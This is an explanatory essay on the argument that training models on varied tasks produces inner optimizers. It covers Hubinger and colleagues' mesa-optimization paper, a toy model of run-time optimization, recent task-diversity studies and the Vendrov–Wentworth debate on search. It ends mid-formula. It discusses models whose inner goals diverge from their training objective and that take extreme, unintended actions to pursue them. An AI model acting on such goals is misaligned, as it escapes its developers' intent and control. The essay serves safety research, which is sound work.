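# The argument that training for generality produces inner optimizers

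## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An inner optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that solves problems by searching through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the model. Some AI safety researchers expect that training a single system to succeed at a wide range of tasks will produce this kind of search even if developers don't program it, because a system that can work out a plan for each new task should outperform one that only has stored answers to old tasks. They also warn that the system's internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on, in which case it could very competently pursue a goal nobody intended.

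The standard source for the argument is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Hanada (2026), in the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, summarizes it in a paragraph: a model that must do well on widely varied inputs can do better by planning than by memorizing, but nothing guarantees that its planning serves the training objective, since the two only have to agree on the training data. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the argument more forcefully. It accepts that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease through good intuition about drugs, but argues that curing ageing seems to require a dogged, strategic system, so companies that keep taking on harder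 problems will end up with driven AIs.

Doggedness, though, is a kind of behavior: persisting at obstacles, adapting plans, and finding out what one needs to know. Hubinger and colleagues are describing an algorithm, and inferring that algorithm from the behavior requires a separate argument, which is the least secure part of the case.

### Training as selection

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and each setting of the parameters defines a different model. Developers choose a score, either a loss that measures error or a reward that measures success. They then use gradient descent to calculate which small change to each parameter would improve the score, make those changes, and repeat the process many times. This training selects one model from an enormous number of possible models because its outputs score well,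 and no one writes the procedure that the model uses to produce those outputs.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the "base optimizer" and the loss or reward the "base objective". In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, the base objective is generally the model's expected total reward.

"Selection" describes training only loosely. In the comments on *Optimisation*, an online essay that contrasts systems shaped by selection with systems that use prediction to reach a goal, one reader objected that gradient descent keeps no pool of candidates and discards none. It changes a single model in small steps. Another reader replied that each step is itself a choice among possible local steps. The objection has some force, because training may never find a high-scoring model if no path of small improvements leads to it. But the word is accurate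 in that a model's score depends on its outputs, regardless of what happens inside it.

### Optimizers and bottle caps

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches parameter settings for ones with a better score, and so is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. An inner optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and the inner objective is the objective it uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call these the "mesa-optimizer" and "mesa-objective", with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". "Inner optimizer" refers to the whole network, described by the algorithm it runs, rather than to a smaller agent inside it.

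The paper's best-known illustration is a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not run a search or represent an objective. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible shapes for one that would hold water. Most image classifiers are like the cap in this respect. Gradient descent has tuned them for low error, but they generally do not search for anything themselves. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate a system's purpose, which is the job that an outside process shaped it for, from its goal, which is the objective of its own search. Every trained model has a purpose in this sense, but finding out whether it also has a goal requires looking inside it.

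The paper uses "behavioural objective" for the objective that best explains a system's behaviour, which is what a perfect method for inferring rewards from actions would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective, so having one doesn't show that a system is an optimizer. The bottle cap's could be a function that gives 1 if the cap does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise, which fits the cap's behaviour but is useless for predicting it.

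Defining optimizers by their internals avoids this, but the definition is hard to apply. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that researchers could see too little of the inside of neural networks to tell easily whether a given model was one. Some cases are also borderline. A heuristic is a stored rule that maps situations to good actions, or narrows a search, without comparing whole plans. A network that compares ten candidate moves proposed by excellent heuristics meets the definition, even though the heuristics account for nearly all of its performance.

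Some writers, such as John Wentworth in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), have in mind a more ambitious kind of search, called general-purpose search. This is a fairly self-contained part of the system that takes in any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. Wentworth warns against picturing search as listing every action and checking its consequences. General-purpose search is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can pursue a different goal if given one. It uses a world model, which is information inside the system that lets it predict how the environment will respond to actions. For example, a navigation app has a map and can plan a route to any address, but it has no destination of its own. Similarly, finding general-purpose search in a network would not yet show that the network has a lasting inner objective.

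### Behaviour and structure

In this literature, a system's behaviour is the full record of which outputs it gives for which inputs, and its structure is the mechanism that produces those outputs. Different structures can produce the same behaviour. *Behavior versus structure*, a short explainer from the research group Dovetail, gives the example of x + x and 2x, which are equal for every x but prescribe different operations. It also gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list using different steps. Any function a computer can calculate has infinitely many algorithms that calculate it.

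Neural networks can also behave identically while differing internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one image shows everything the network does, and an additional image for each neuron shows what that neuron contributes. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary process called Picbreeder, the other from conventional gradient descent. The evolved network was built from orderly, reusable parts. In the network trained by gradient descent, the pieces of what should have been a single concept were scattered and tangled up with unrelated ones, and when the researchers varied the weights of such networks, the underlying concepts varied far less cleanly. The comparison proves that networks with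 very different internals can behave identically. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because neither network plans or acts, and because the difference appeared when the researchers altered the networks, not when they supplied new inputs.

A system's internal structure matters for predicting its behaviour because training never covers every possible input, and the structure determines what the system does on the rest. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, points out that the rule "stay against the left wall" solves every maze without loops and requires no planning. Hubinger, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, describes training a model on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. Combining these examples gives three candidates: a wall-follower, a planner that heads for the exit, and a planner that heads for green arrows. If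 the base objective counts only arrivals at the exit, and the training mazes have no loops, all three score perfectly. If the mazes then have loops and the arrow is in the middle, the wall-follower may go round in circles, the first planner still finds the exit, and the second goes efficiently to the arrow instead of the exit.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that gradient descent works mostly on behaviour and that people understand very little about network internals, so a behavioural definition of "optimizer" might be easier to reason with. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish candidates like these, because they score alike. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, which are a training method's tendencies to favour some models, such as simpler ones, over others that fit the data equally well. Judging whether those biases favour optimizers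 requires knowing what an optimizer looks like internally.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a hypothetical mouse that learns to find cheese in a grid while registering only that it is after something yellow. The mouse is directed toward cheese but does not represent cheese internally, so that part of its goal depends on its surroundings. This suggests that we can't read a complete goal off a network's internals. It is a weaker objection to studying internal structure, because someone who knew that the mouse tracked yellow could predict that it would also pursue a lemon placed in the grid.

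### The agent-like structure conjecture

The agent-like structure conjecture is the claim that a system which robustly steers the world toward particular outcomes very probably contains a world model and a search process. Altair's version adds a third component, a representation of the system's values, which the system uses to choose among the outcomes it predicts. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Altair does not yet consider it a conjecture in the mathematical sense, because its main terms have not been defined.

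### Five premises

The full argument needs five premises, though Hubinger and colleagues do not present it as a numbered proof, and other proponents stress different parts of it.

1. Training selects for competence across many tasks, most of them new to the model when it meets them. Task diversity, the number of different situations in training that call for different behaviour, has to be high. Tic-tac-toe will not do, since a few simple rules play it perfectly.

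2. Such competence requires search over a world model toward a represented goal, or else search is the cheapest way to supply it. Much hangs on which half of this sentence one defends.

3. Gradient descent can find such internals. That some setting of the parameters would implement a search is not enough. Training has to be able to reach it by small improvements, and a search algorithm may yield no benefit until a good part of it is in place.

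4. The goal is a standing one of the system's own, and it may differ from the base objective. "Standing" means that it persists from one task to the next instead of arriving with each request, as an address arrives in a navigation app. The possible mismatch comes from the fact that many motives can produce the same trained behaviour. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines an AI trained to paint a barn red: it might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, for bright colours or for its owner's approving looks.

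5. Capable pursuit of that goal is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that takes extreme actions, outside anything its designers intended, in order to score higher on its inner objective. They are most concerned about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world. A maze-runner with a fondness for green arrows threatens no one.

The premises need different kinds of evidence, and evidence for one may not support another. If researchers examined a game-playing network and found that it compares future moves, that would support the third premise and give some support to the second, but it would not show whether the network has a goal that outlasts the game. The link between search and goals is also an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that their real worry is powerful optimization in some coherent but unsafe direction. They assume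 that search is enough structure to make coherent objectives likely, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. A system might therefore be dangerous in the way they fear without being an inner optimizer, and some inner optimizers might have no coherent aim to worry about.

### A strong version and a weak one

The second premise has two readings. On the strong reading, any system that is competent across enough new tasks must contain search, whatever process built the system. On the weak reading, other internal mechanisms could produce the same competence, but training is more likely to arrive at search, for example because search is simpler to encode or copes better with novelty.

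Only the strong version needs the agent-like structure conjecture in full, because it infers a system's internals from its competence alone. One practical system that handled a wide range of new situations using only heuristics would seriously weaken the strong version. The weak version could still be true if gradient descent seldom produces such systems. It depends on how designs compare under particular training conditions, so it may hold for one way of building AI but not another. Hubinger and colleagues defend something close to the weak version. They expect a bias toward short descriptions to favour inner optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them, and they call their own work speculative.

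*General agents contain world models* (2025) supports only part of the strong version. It proves, under stated assumptions, that an agent which performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It does not show whether the agent searches over that model or has a goal of its own.

The conjecture matters a good deal for safety work. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* explains that if it is mostly true, observers could bound how agent-like a system is inside just by watching how well it performs. If it is false, systems can perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being built like agents, and Dovetail concludes that these would be less dangerous. That conclusion assumes that the danger comes from agent-like structure. A large enough set of heuristics that reliably pushed the world toward a bad outcome would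 also do harm, even without search.

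## Why varied tasks would favour planning at run time

The weak version of the second premise requires a reason to expect that training will produce search instead of a large stock of heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues offer one using a toy mathematical model. Training can either prepare behaviour in advance or produce a system that works out what to do at run time, when it is handling a particular task. Preparing behaviour in advance becomes less effective as tasks become more varied, because the same amount of training has to cover all of them.

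### Counting optimization in bits

The toy model treats optimization as narrowing down a space of possible policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each halving of the space counts as one bit of optimization power, so ten bits narrow it to one policy in 1,024 and twenty bits to about one in a million. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, because a process that narrows the space too little leaves in policies that perform badly.

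In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of the same argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, one reader asked how many halvings gradient descent performs. Another commenter suggested using the share of all possible parameter settings that would score at least as well as the trained network. If that share is 1 in 1,024, training has applied ten bits, or ten halvings. Gradient descent does not literally halve anything, but this measure gives the idea a meaning. It is informal, because parameters vary continuously and there is no natural way to count their settings.

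Training can supply the bits by tuning the network's ready-made responses, or the trained network can supply them at run time by selecting good actions for its current task. Similarly, a chess player can memorize openings before a game or calculate moves during it.

### The trade-off

The toy model has four quantities:

- N is the number of instances of the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
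- P is the optimization power of the base optimizer, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the trained system applies to each instance at run time.
- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to find a system capable of applying x.

After paying f(x), training has P − f(x) left for tuning ready-made behaviour. No two instances share a policy, so training has to divide this remainder among all N of them. Run-time power does not have to be divided, because the system can direct all of it at whichever instance it currently faces. The total for each instance is therefore

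(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P. Suppose that f is smooth and that each extra bit of run-time power costs more than the one before. Then the best x, if training can afford it, is where the derivative of the total equals zero:

1 − f′(x)/N = 0, so f′(x) = N

Gaining one more bit at run time takes f′(x) bits of training. Those bits would have added only f′(x)/N to each instance if they had been used for tuning instead. The extra run-time bit is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is below N, so a larger N justifies using more training bits to gain it.

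P does not appear in this condition, so once training is long enough to reach the best x, more training does not change x and goes entirely into tuning. Run-time work therefore makes up a smaller share of the total as training increases.

The formula also adds two quantities that may not be comparable. Training narrows down the possible parameter settings, while the trained system narrows down the possible actions or plans, and one bit of narrowing may not improve performance by the same amount in both cases.

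### A worked example

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. For illustration, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best x is N/2. This is possible only up to x = 100, where f(x) equals P.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without run-time work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
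| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, run-time work adds 0.25 per cent to the total. With 100 it adds 25 per cent, and with 1,000 it increases the total tenfold. The totals still get smaller further down the table because a more varied environment is harder to prepare for, and run-time work makes up for only part of the loss.

The choice of x² means that the first few bits of run-time power take almost no training effort, which is generous if half a search algorithm is useless. Suppose instead that training must put 2,500 into set-up before x can rise above zero. Run-time work is then not worthwhile with 10 instances. It breaks even at 100, and at 1,000 it gives a total of about 87, against 10 without it. This set-up requirement turns the gradual shift into a threshold, and a system trained below the threshold would rely on heuristics alone.

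### How many tasks are really different

The argument depends mostly on N. Suppose that the 1,000 instances fall into 20 families, and that a single policy handles every instance in a family. The effective N is then 20, so the best x is 10 and the total is 505, of which tuning supplies 495. This leaves almost no case for run-time work, even though the system still faces 1,000 tasks.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that N is somewhat vague. It is unclear, for example, whether N is larger for an environment whose broad features stay the same while its details vary at random, or for one that contains two very different categories, each with similar members. They suggest imagining that diversity changes at one level while everything else stays fixed. That is enough to determine the direction of variety's effect, but not the value of N for any actual training set.

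Readers of the online version proposed cases near both extremes. In one, a player adds an A or a B to a string each turn, and a cryptographic hash function then scrambles the result. After ten turns, one bit of the string decides the winner. The player learns nothing useful about one starting string by practising with another, so they have to work through the possibilities afresh each time. At the other extreme, a reader pointed out that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text.

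The GPT-2 example shows a problem with the definition of N. A system that solves every maze with one search routine also has, in a sense, a single policy, so N is useful only if it counts the different ready-made responses a system would need if it could not work anything out at run time.

For *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world that makes this kind of counting easier. An agent moves around a map and combines objects in the right order to make a target object. The researchers can vary the map, the identity of the objects, or the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which. The agent can reuse an order of steps it already knows on a new map or with new objects, but each new structure needs its own order. The shorter recipes are parts of the longer ones, so Seth and colleagues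 treat a set of 6n tasks as having an effective diversity of only n.

Seth and colleagues' results conflict with the toy model's assumption that instances share nothing, so that tuning for one never helps with another. They trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures in each set, the success rate at the end of a set's training rose from about 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it reached only 0.81 on the tenth. But the agents trained with 256 of each also improved on the first set, from about 0.77 to 0.93 over the sequence, although they never practised it again. Seth and colleagues infer that training kept improving how the agents handled what the tasks had in common, while the agents became worse at specializing.

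Even a correct count of distinct tasks does not measure how different they are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to infer a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. Each rule multiplied ten input numbers by ten hidden weights and added up the results, so a rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. They drew training rules from within a set angle of one direction and widened the angle from one network to the next.

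Training used a fresh rule for every prompt, so even the narrowest cap supplied effectively unlimited tasks. Yet when the cap extended less than about 120 degrees from its centre, the networks did well only on rules inside it. With wider caps, they did well on rules in every direction, including ones nearly opposite the centre. Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 more networks, varying the number of rules from 4 to 2,048 and the width of the cap, and found that a large number of rules did not make up for a narrow cap. Some networks failed on all new rules, some succeeded only on new rules inside the cap, and some succeeded on new rules everywhere.

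### What N might be for today's general models

Simulated environments for reinforcement learning have become central to how leading companies train their models, according to the research group Epoch AI. The companies began with mathematics and coding and have since added other kinds of tasks. Several results suggest that N is much smaller than the number of tasks.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more attempts at existing tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new environments with different rules. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted curves to the benefit from each kind of data. In all 21 settings tested, new environments had the largest exponent, followed by new tasks and then additional attempts. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the exponents were 0.36, 0.23 and 0.09. A likely reason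 is that tasks within one environment overlap heavily. If so, the number of environments is a better guide to N than the number of tasks.

The number of tasks can be a poor guide to their variety. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes 43,300 artificial business tasks, of which a training run used 3,200. Those 3,200 still covered 2,313 environments, so the run lost much less variety than the drop in task numbers suggests. But the environments drew on only 638 different tools, and many of the environments may call for much the same behaviour.

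Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, tried to measure such overlap. They collected records of agents working in 200 visual environments and had GPT-5 break these down into abilities, such as identifying a target's position. This gave 72 core abilities, and 30 well-chosen environments covered all of them. Training on those 30 could beat training on the full pool. When they held total computing power fixed and added types of environment, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell.

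It would be wrong to conclude that N was 30, because two puzzles that both require an agent to find a target can still need quite different plans. Tasks can therefore share abilities without sharing a policy. The fluctuating performance could also reflect conflicts between environments, which Zhu and colleagues found to be worse when agents worked from images than from the same information as text.

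There is also evidence that today's tasks are not all of one kind. *Vero* (2026), which describes a training method for visual reasoning, compares models each trained on one of six categories of task. Training on one category often left performance on the others unchanged or made it worse. Training on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of examples, removed the losses. The models' written reasoning also differed considerably between categories. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) similarly reports that training a general language model on 21 environments together gave stable gains, while training on one at a time caused severe losses elsewhere.

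A smaller experiment shows that training on related tasks can help a network learn a new one, but that dividing the same amount of training among more tasks can hurt. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on between 1 and 16 integer tasks for the same number of steps, so that more tasks meant less practice on each. They then gave each network twenty examples of a new task, which was to find the number before a given one. Networks trained on four tasks got 0.27 per cent right, and those trained on eight got 72 per cent. The eight tasks included finding the number after a given one, and without that task accuracy fell to about 17 per cent. The sixteen tasks also included it, but networks trained on them got only 21 per cent right, which rose to 36 per cent when the researchers doubled the training.

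The decline from eight tasks to sixteen at least partly fits the toy model's division by N. The importance of one closely related task does not fit, because the toy model assumes that tasks are unrelated. None of these studies gives a value for N, and nobody can determine f from a training run. The toy model therefore cannot show whether current training is varied enough for run-time work to dominate.

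### The price and the limits of run-time work

Hubinger and colleagues assume that f does not depend on N. They reason that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever a system applies it, though they add that the independence is not complete. A reader of the online version called the assumption blatantly false, arguing that effective search relies on domain knowledge and that some problems that are hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is hard in general but easy if the links never form a loop. A defender of the model agreed that f would vary, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, not in how hard it is to obtain.

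The reader's objection seems right for broad systems. Another commenter observed that search works in a new situation only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. A planner that handles kitchens, tax law and chess needs a lot of separate knowledge for each.

Suppose f(x) = Nx²/100, which matches the earlier example at N = 100 and grows in proportion to N. The best x is now 50 at both N = 10 and N = 100. At N = 1,000, training can reach an x of only about 32. That much run-time work is still better than none, by 32 to 10, because each task gets so little tuning. But more variety no longer increases the amount of run-time work, and eventually reduces it.

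Limited computing power at run time also caps x, regardless of N. If the cap were 10 in the original example with 1,000 instances, the total would be 19.9 instead of 100. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues noted that many systems used far more computation in training than at run time, and took this as a reason to expect heuristics. They also thought run-time optimization would be easier for a system that could save intermediate results, because it would have more time to finish its calculations.

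Both conditions have changed. Language models can now write out intermediate steps and read them back, and developers let them work for a long time. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how models learn from feedback while working on a single task for up to 12 hours. The cap on x is therefore much higher now, though most of the increase comes from text and tool use. The model still computes each word with a fixed number of layers.

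### Adapting without searching

In the formula, x is the number of bits that a system contributes after it meets an instance, however it does so. Comparing plans would count, but so would applying a formula to new data.

In one experiment from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. A transformer can assume the urn is one from its training and work out which, or it can estimate the mix of balls directly from the draws, which also works for new urns. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they used the first strategy, and those trained on many behaved as if they used the second. The same shift appeared in two other kinds of task.

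More variety in training thus led to a more general way of adapting at run time, as the toy model suggests. But estimating the mix of balls requires little more than counting. At intermediate levels of variety, longer training could also reverse the shift, moving the networks back toward the urns they had memorized, and wider networks memorized more. The toy model captures part of this, since raising P increases the share of the work that training does. Wurgaft and colleagues explain these effects by a balance between a strategy's accuracy and its simplicity.

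*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) studies a single-layer network simple enough that its training can be solved exactly. The network learns to infer rules much like those of Goddard and colleagues. With one setting of its parameters, it can solve any such rule perfectly, given enough examples in the prompt. It multiplies each example's answer by a measure of how closely that example's input matches the new input, then averages and rescales the results. This fixed calculation lets it adapt to rules it has never seen without comparing candidate answers.

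Some researchers argue that larger transformers solve these problems by running something like gradient descent internally. That would count as search on a broad reading of the definition. But its objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt, not a goal about the world, and that objective would change with the next prompt.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern at a larger scale. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time, with and without step-by-step written reasoning, and tested it in others. When the model was trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares, its success rate on the puzzle rose by 61 percentage points without reasoning and 36 points with it. In a simulated household, however, the Sokoban-trained model succeeded 9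 per cent of the time without reasoning and 20 per cent with it. Ready-made responses were enough for the environment the model had trained in, but reasoning at run time helped in the unfamiliar one.

The pattern did not always hold. After training on a simulated shopping site from one of two starting points, the model did better in other environments without reasoning than with it. Reinforcement learning usually lowered success outside the training environment, with or without reasoning, so reasoning mostly helped the model keep abilities it already had.

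Written reasoning is computation at run time, but it need not involve search. A model can produce a long chain of steps by recalling a familiar procedure and filling in the details. If it compares several plans, it may judge them against a goal from the prompt.

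## Whether training prefers one general search procedure to many special rules

Training on varied tasks favors systems that adapt at run time, but a system can adapt without searching, by recalling a familiar procedure or applying a formula. The usual argument for expecting search in particular is that it is compact, because a procedure that can solve many problems takes less space to describe than a list of their solutions.

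Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a system trained on a single maze. It receives the maze as input and must output a path. Suppose the maze has 10,000 forks with two branches each. A list of the right turns then takes 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions could settle on the general program without ever seeing a second maze. This argument from compactness doesn't depend on the optimization-power model, which gives almost no reason for run-time work when there is only one instance. But it doesn't apply to a classifier trained on random noise, where nothing is shorter than memorizing the answers because the data has no shared structure.

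### Compactness and generality

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) makes this case more fully, starting with how training finds solutions. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more of them can vary without changing what the network does. The policy therefore occupies a larger share of all possible parameter settings, and training is more likely to find it. For example, in a network with 100 parameters that can each take ten values, a policy that depends on 20 of them corresponds to 10⁸⁰ settings, while one that depends on 50 corresponds to 10⁵⁰.

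Varied tasks rule out policies that work in just a few situations. Among the rest, a policy built from a few general parts needs fewer parameters than one built from many special parts. Wentworth concludes that training should favour general heuristics, general methods for producing heuristics, and general-purpose search, as long as the network can express them and the environment varies enough. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis added that problems too new for memorized answers push more directly towards generality, and that developers recreate this pressure when they avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this.

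Search also tends to contain smaller searches. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder may first have to find routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. A procedure that takes its destination as an input can solve these subproblems by calling itself with Sacramento in place of Seattle, which a procedure with Seattle built into it could not do. This is why Wentworth expects the search to be retargetable. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that the same reasoning applies even to a system trained for a single goal, if it breaks that goal into subproblems.

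### Heuristics that serve many goals

Most real problems have too many possible plans to compare them all, so practical search relies on heuristics, which tend to be specialized. If a system needed a new set of heuristics for every goal, a general search procedure would save little space compared with many special rules. Wentworth gives two reasons to think a system would not need a new set for every goal.

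A system can generate heuristics by problem relaxation. It ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, it can ignore the walls, so the shortest route to the exit becomes a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. The search algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") can use this length to estimate how far each square is from the exit. It adds the estimate to the number of steps it took to reach the square, and explores the squares with the lowest totals first. The estimate can be far too low when a long wall is in the way, but it is never too high, because walls can't make a route shorter. This guarantees that A* finds a shortest route if there is one.

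The other reason is that heuristics often depend on the environment but very little on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance works for almost any start and exit, because the exit's position is an input to the calculation, but it doesn't help in moderating an online debate. Similarly, someone with a full calendar should probably look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a visit to the cinema. Wentworth attributes this to an environment placing the same constraints, such as physical laws and limited time and money, on nearly everything one does in it.

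Leon Lang, another commenter, asked whether solving the subproblems still requires proposing options and rejecting the bad ones. Wentworth replied that this method is fine for small problems, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. Ten decisions with ten options each allow ten billion combinations, but someone who can make the decisions separately considers only 100 options.

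Lang also observed that a system needs to understand a problem fairly well to know which constraints it can usefully ignore. This is a more serious difficulty for the argument from compactness. Problem relaxation can make general search efficient, but the knowledge it requires also takes up parameters.

### Short programs are not cheap programs

Earlier that month, Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, had challenged the idea that training favours short programs at all. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of a program's simplicity, is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing, regardless of running time. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably among the shortest sorting programs, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

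Vendrov thinks people expect search because they are used to programs written by people. A programmer's time usually costs much more than a computer's, so programmers write short programs even if they take more computation. With gradient descent, by contrast, the developers fix the size of the network in advance, and with it the amount of computation. Vendrov imagines a budget of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answers within that budget, and doesn't reward leaving any of it unused.

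When a network has a fixed amount of computation, using some of it for search leaves less for everything else. If judging one chess position well takes ten layers, a 50-layer network can make only five such judgements in sequence. It can judge several positions in parallel, but then each gets a smaller share of the network. A policy that uses all 50 layers to recognize the type of position may well choose better moves. Vendrov therefore thinks training is more likely to produce a diffuse collection of heuristics than search.

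*Searching for Search* adds that search may not be compact inside a transformer. Information passes through the layers once for each word the model produces, and every layer has its own parameters. A search that evaluates a plan, revises it and evaluates it again therefore needs a separate copy of the evaluator for each round. If the evaluator takes a million parameters, 20 rounds take 20 million. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay posted online, makes the same criticism of Hubinger and colleagues, arguing that a search loop is short in a programming language because the programmer can write the loop once.

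The criticism applies to repeated steps within a single pass. But a transformer uses the same layer at every position in its text, so it can apply one evaluator to many candidates in parallel. It also reuses all its layers each time it produces another word, so it can loop if it can write down intermediate results.

Vendrov grants several exceptions. The argument is only about search, so training could still produce control systems, which continually adjust their actions without comparing plans. A thermostat, for example, represents a desired temperature and acts on the difference between it and the current one. Training might also produce search where there are few regularities for heuristics to exploit, as in randomized mazes. Search has little or no disadvantage there, so a preference for simplicity could be enough to favor it. Future training methods might also tightly limit how much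 information training can put into a network, for instance because many distant computers have to share updates over slow connections.

After reading Wentworth's reply, Vendrov added its two main points to this list of exceptions. He called problem relaxation a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained systems, which he now considered substantially more likely. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly. He still thought the argument from compactness was wrong for the methods of the time.

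### What each of them means by search

The dispute was partly about the meaning of "search". Vendrov uses the word to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth uses it to mean any process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it, however few candidates it looks at.

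Vendrov and Wentworth classify human planning differently. Vendrov estimates that a person working on a hard problem directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on abstractions and analogies, which he calls "not very search-like". Wentworth considers human planning a model case of search. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would also include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations by direct calculation and never considers a wrong answer. Wentworth's definition excludes methods that work on only a few kinds of problem, but the boundary is unclear.

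One commenter told Vendrov that his result was not very interesting for safety if it ruled out only literally going through candidates one by one. This seems right, because a system that can produce a plan for almost any goal could be dangerous even if it considers only three plans. Vendrov replied that he had in mind systems that behave as if they were comparing many options, especially in situations unlike their training. His intuition is that such systems are more brittle than control systems of similar ability and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new situations.

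Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's essay, suggested a middle position. He reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals, but allows that a skilled problem-solver may need only one. Someone fitting a line to data might recall the standard formula, check that it suits the problem, and use it. They consider only one method, but would have rejected it if there had been too many variables for the calculation to be practical. On this view, finding out whether a network searches requires knowing what it would have done with a bad proposal, not just how many proposals it makes.

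### Whether small weights mean short programs

Even with the definitions settled, the two disagree about what training favours. Developers commonly use weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters, or weights, toward zero during training. Vendrov believes that networks generalize because doing so keeps their weights small overall, and that small weights are not the same as a short description. He also argued that if a policy left most parameters free to vary, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of ten or more. In practice, he said, its performance collapsed when it was shrunk by more than a factor of about two.

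Lucius Bushnaq answered that a factor of two is already a lot. He also pointed out that the freedom may lie in combinations of parameters, so there may be no individual parameters to delete. Models less than a tenth of GPT-3's size have since outperformed it, but developers trained them from scratch on more data, so they don't show how far GPT-3 itself could shrink. Bushnaq also said he had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov replied that his view would depend on whether they were.

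Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves such an equivalence for one kind of network: a transformer that applies the same block over and over, has unlimited working memory, and stores its weights to a fixed precision. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function. Measure each weight in multiples of the smallest non-zero value the network can store. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for a network that computes the function is then approximately

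K / log₂ K

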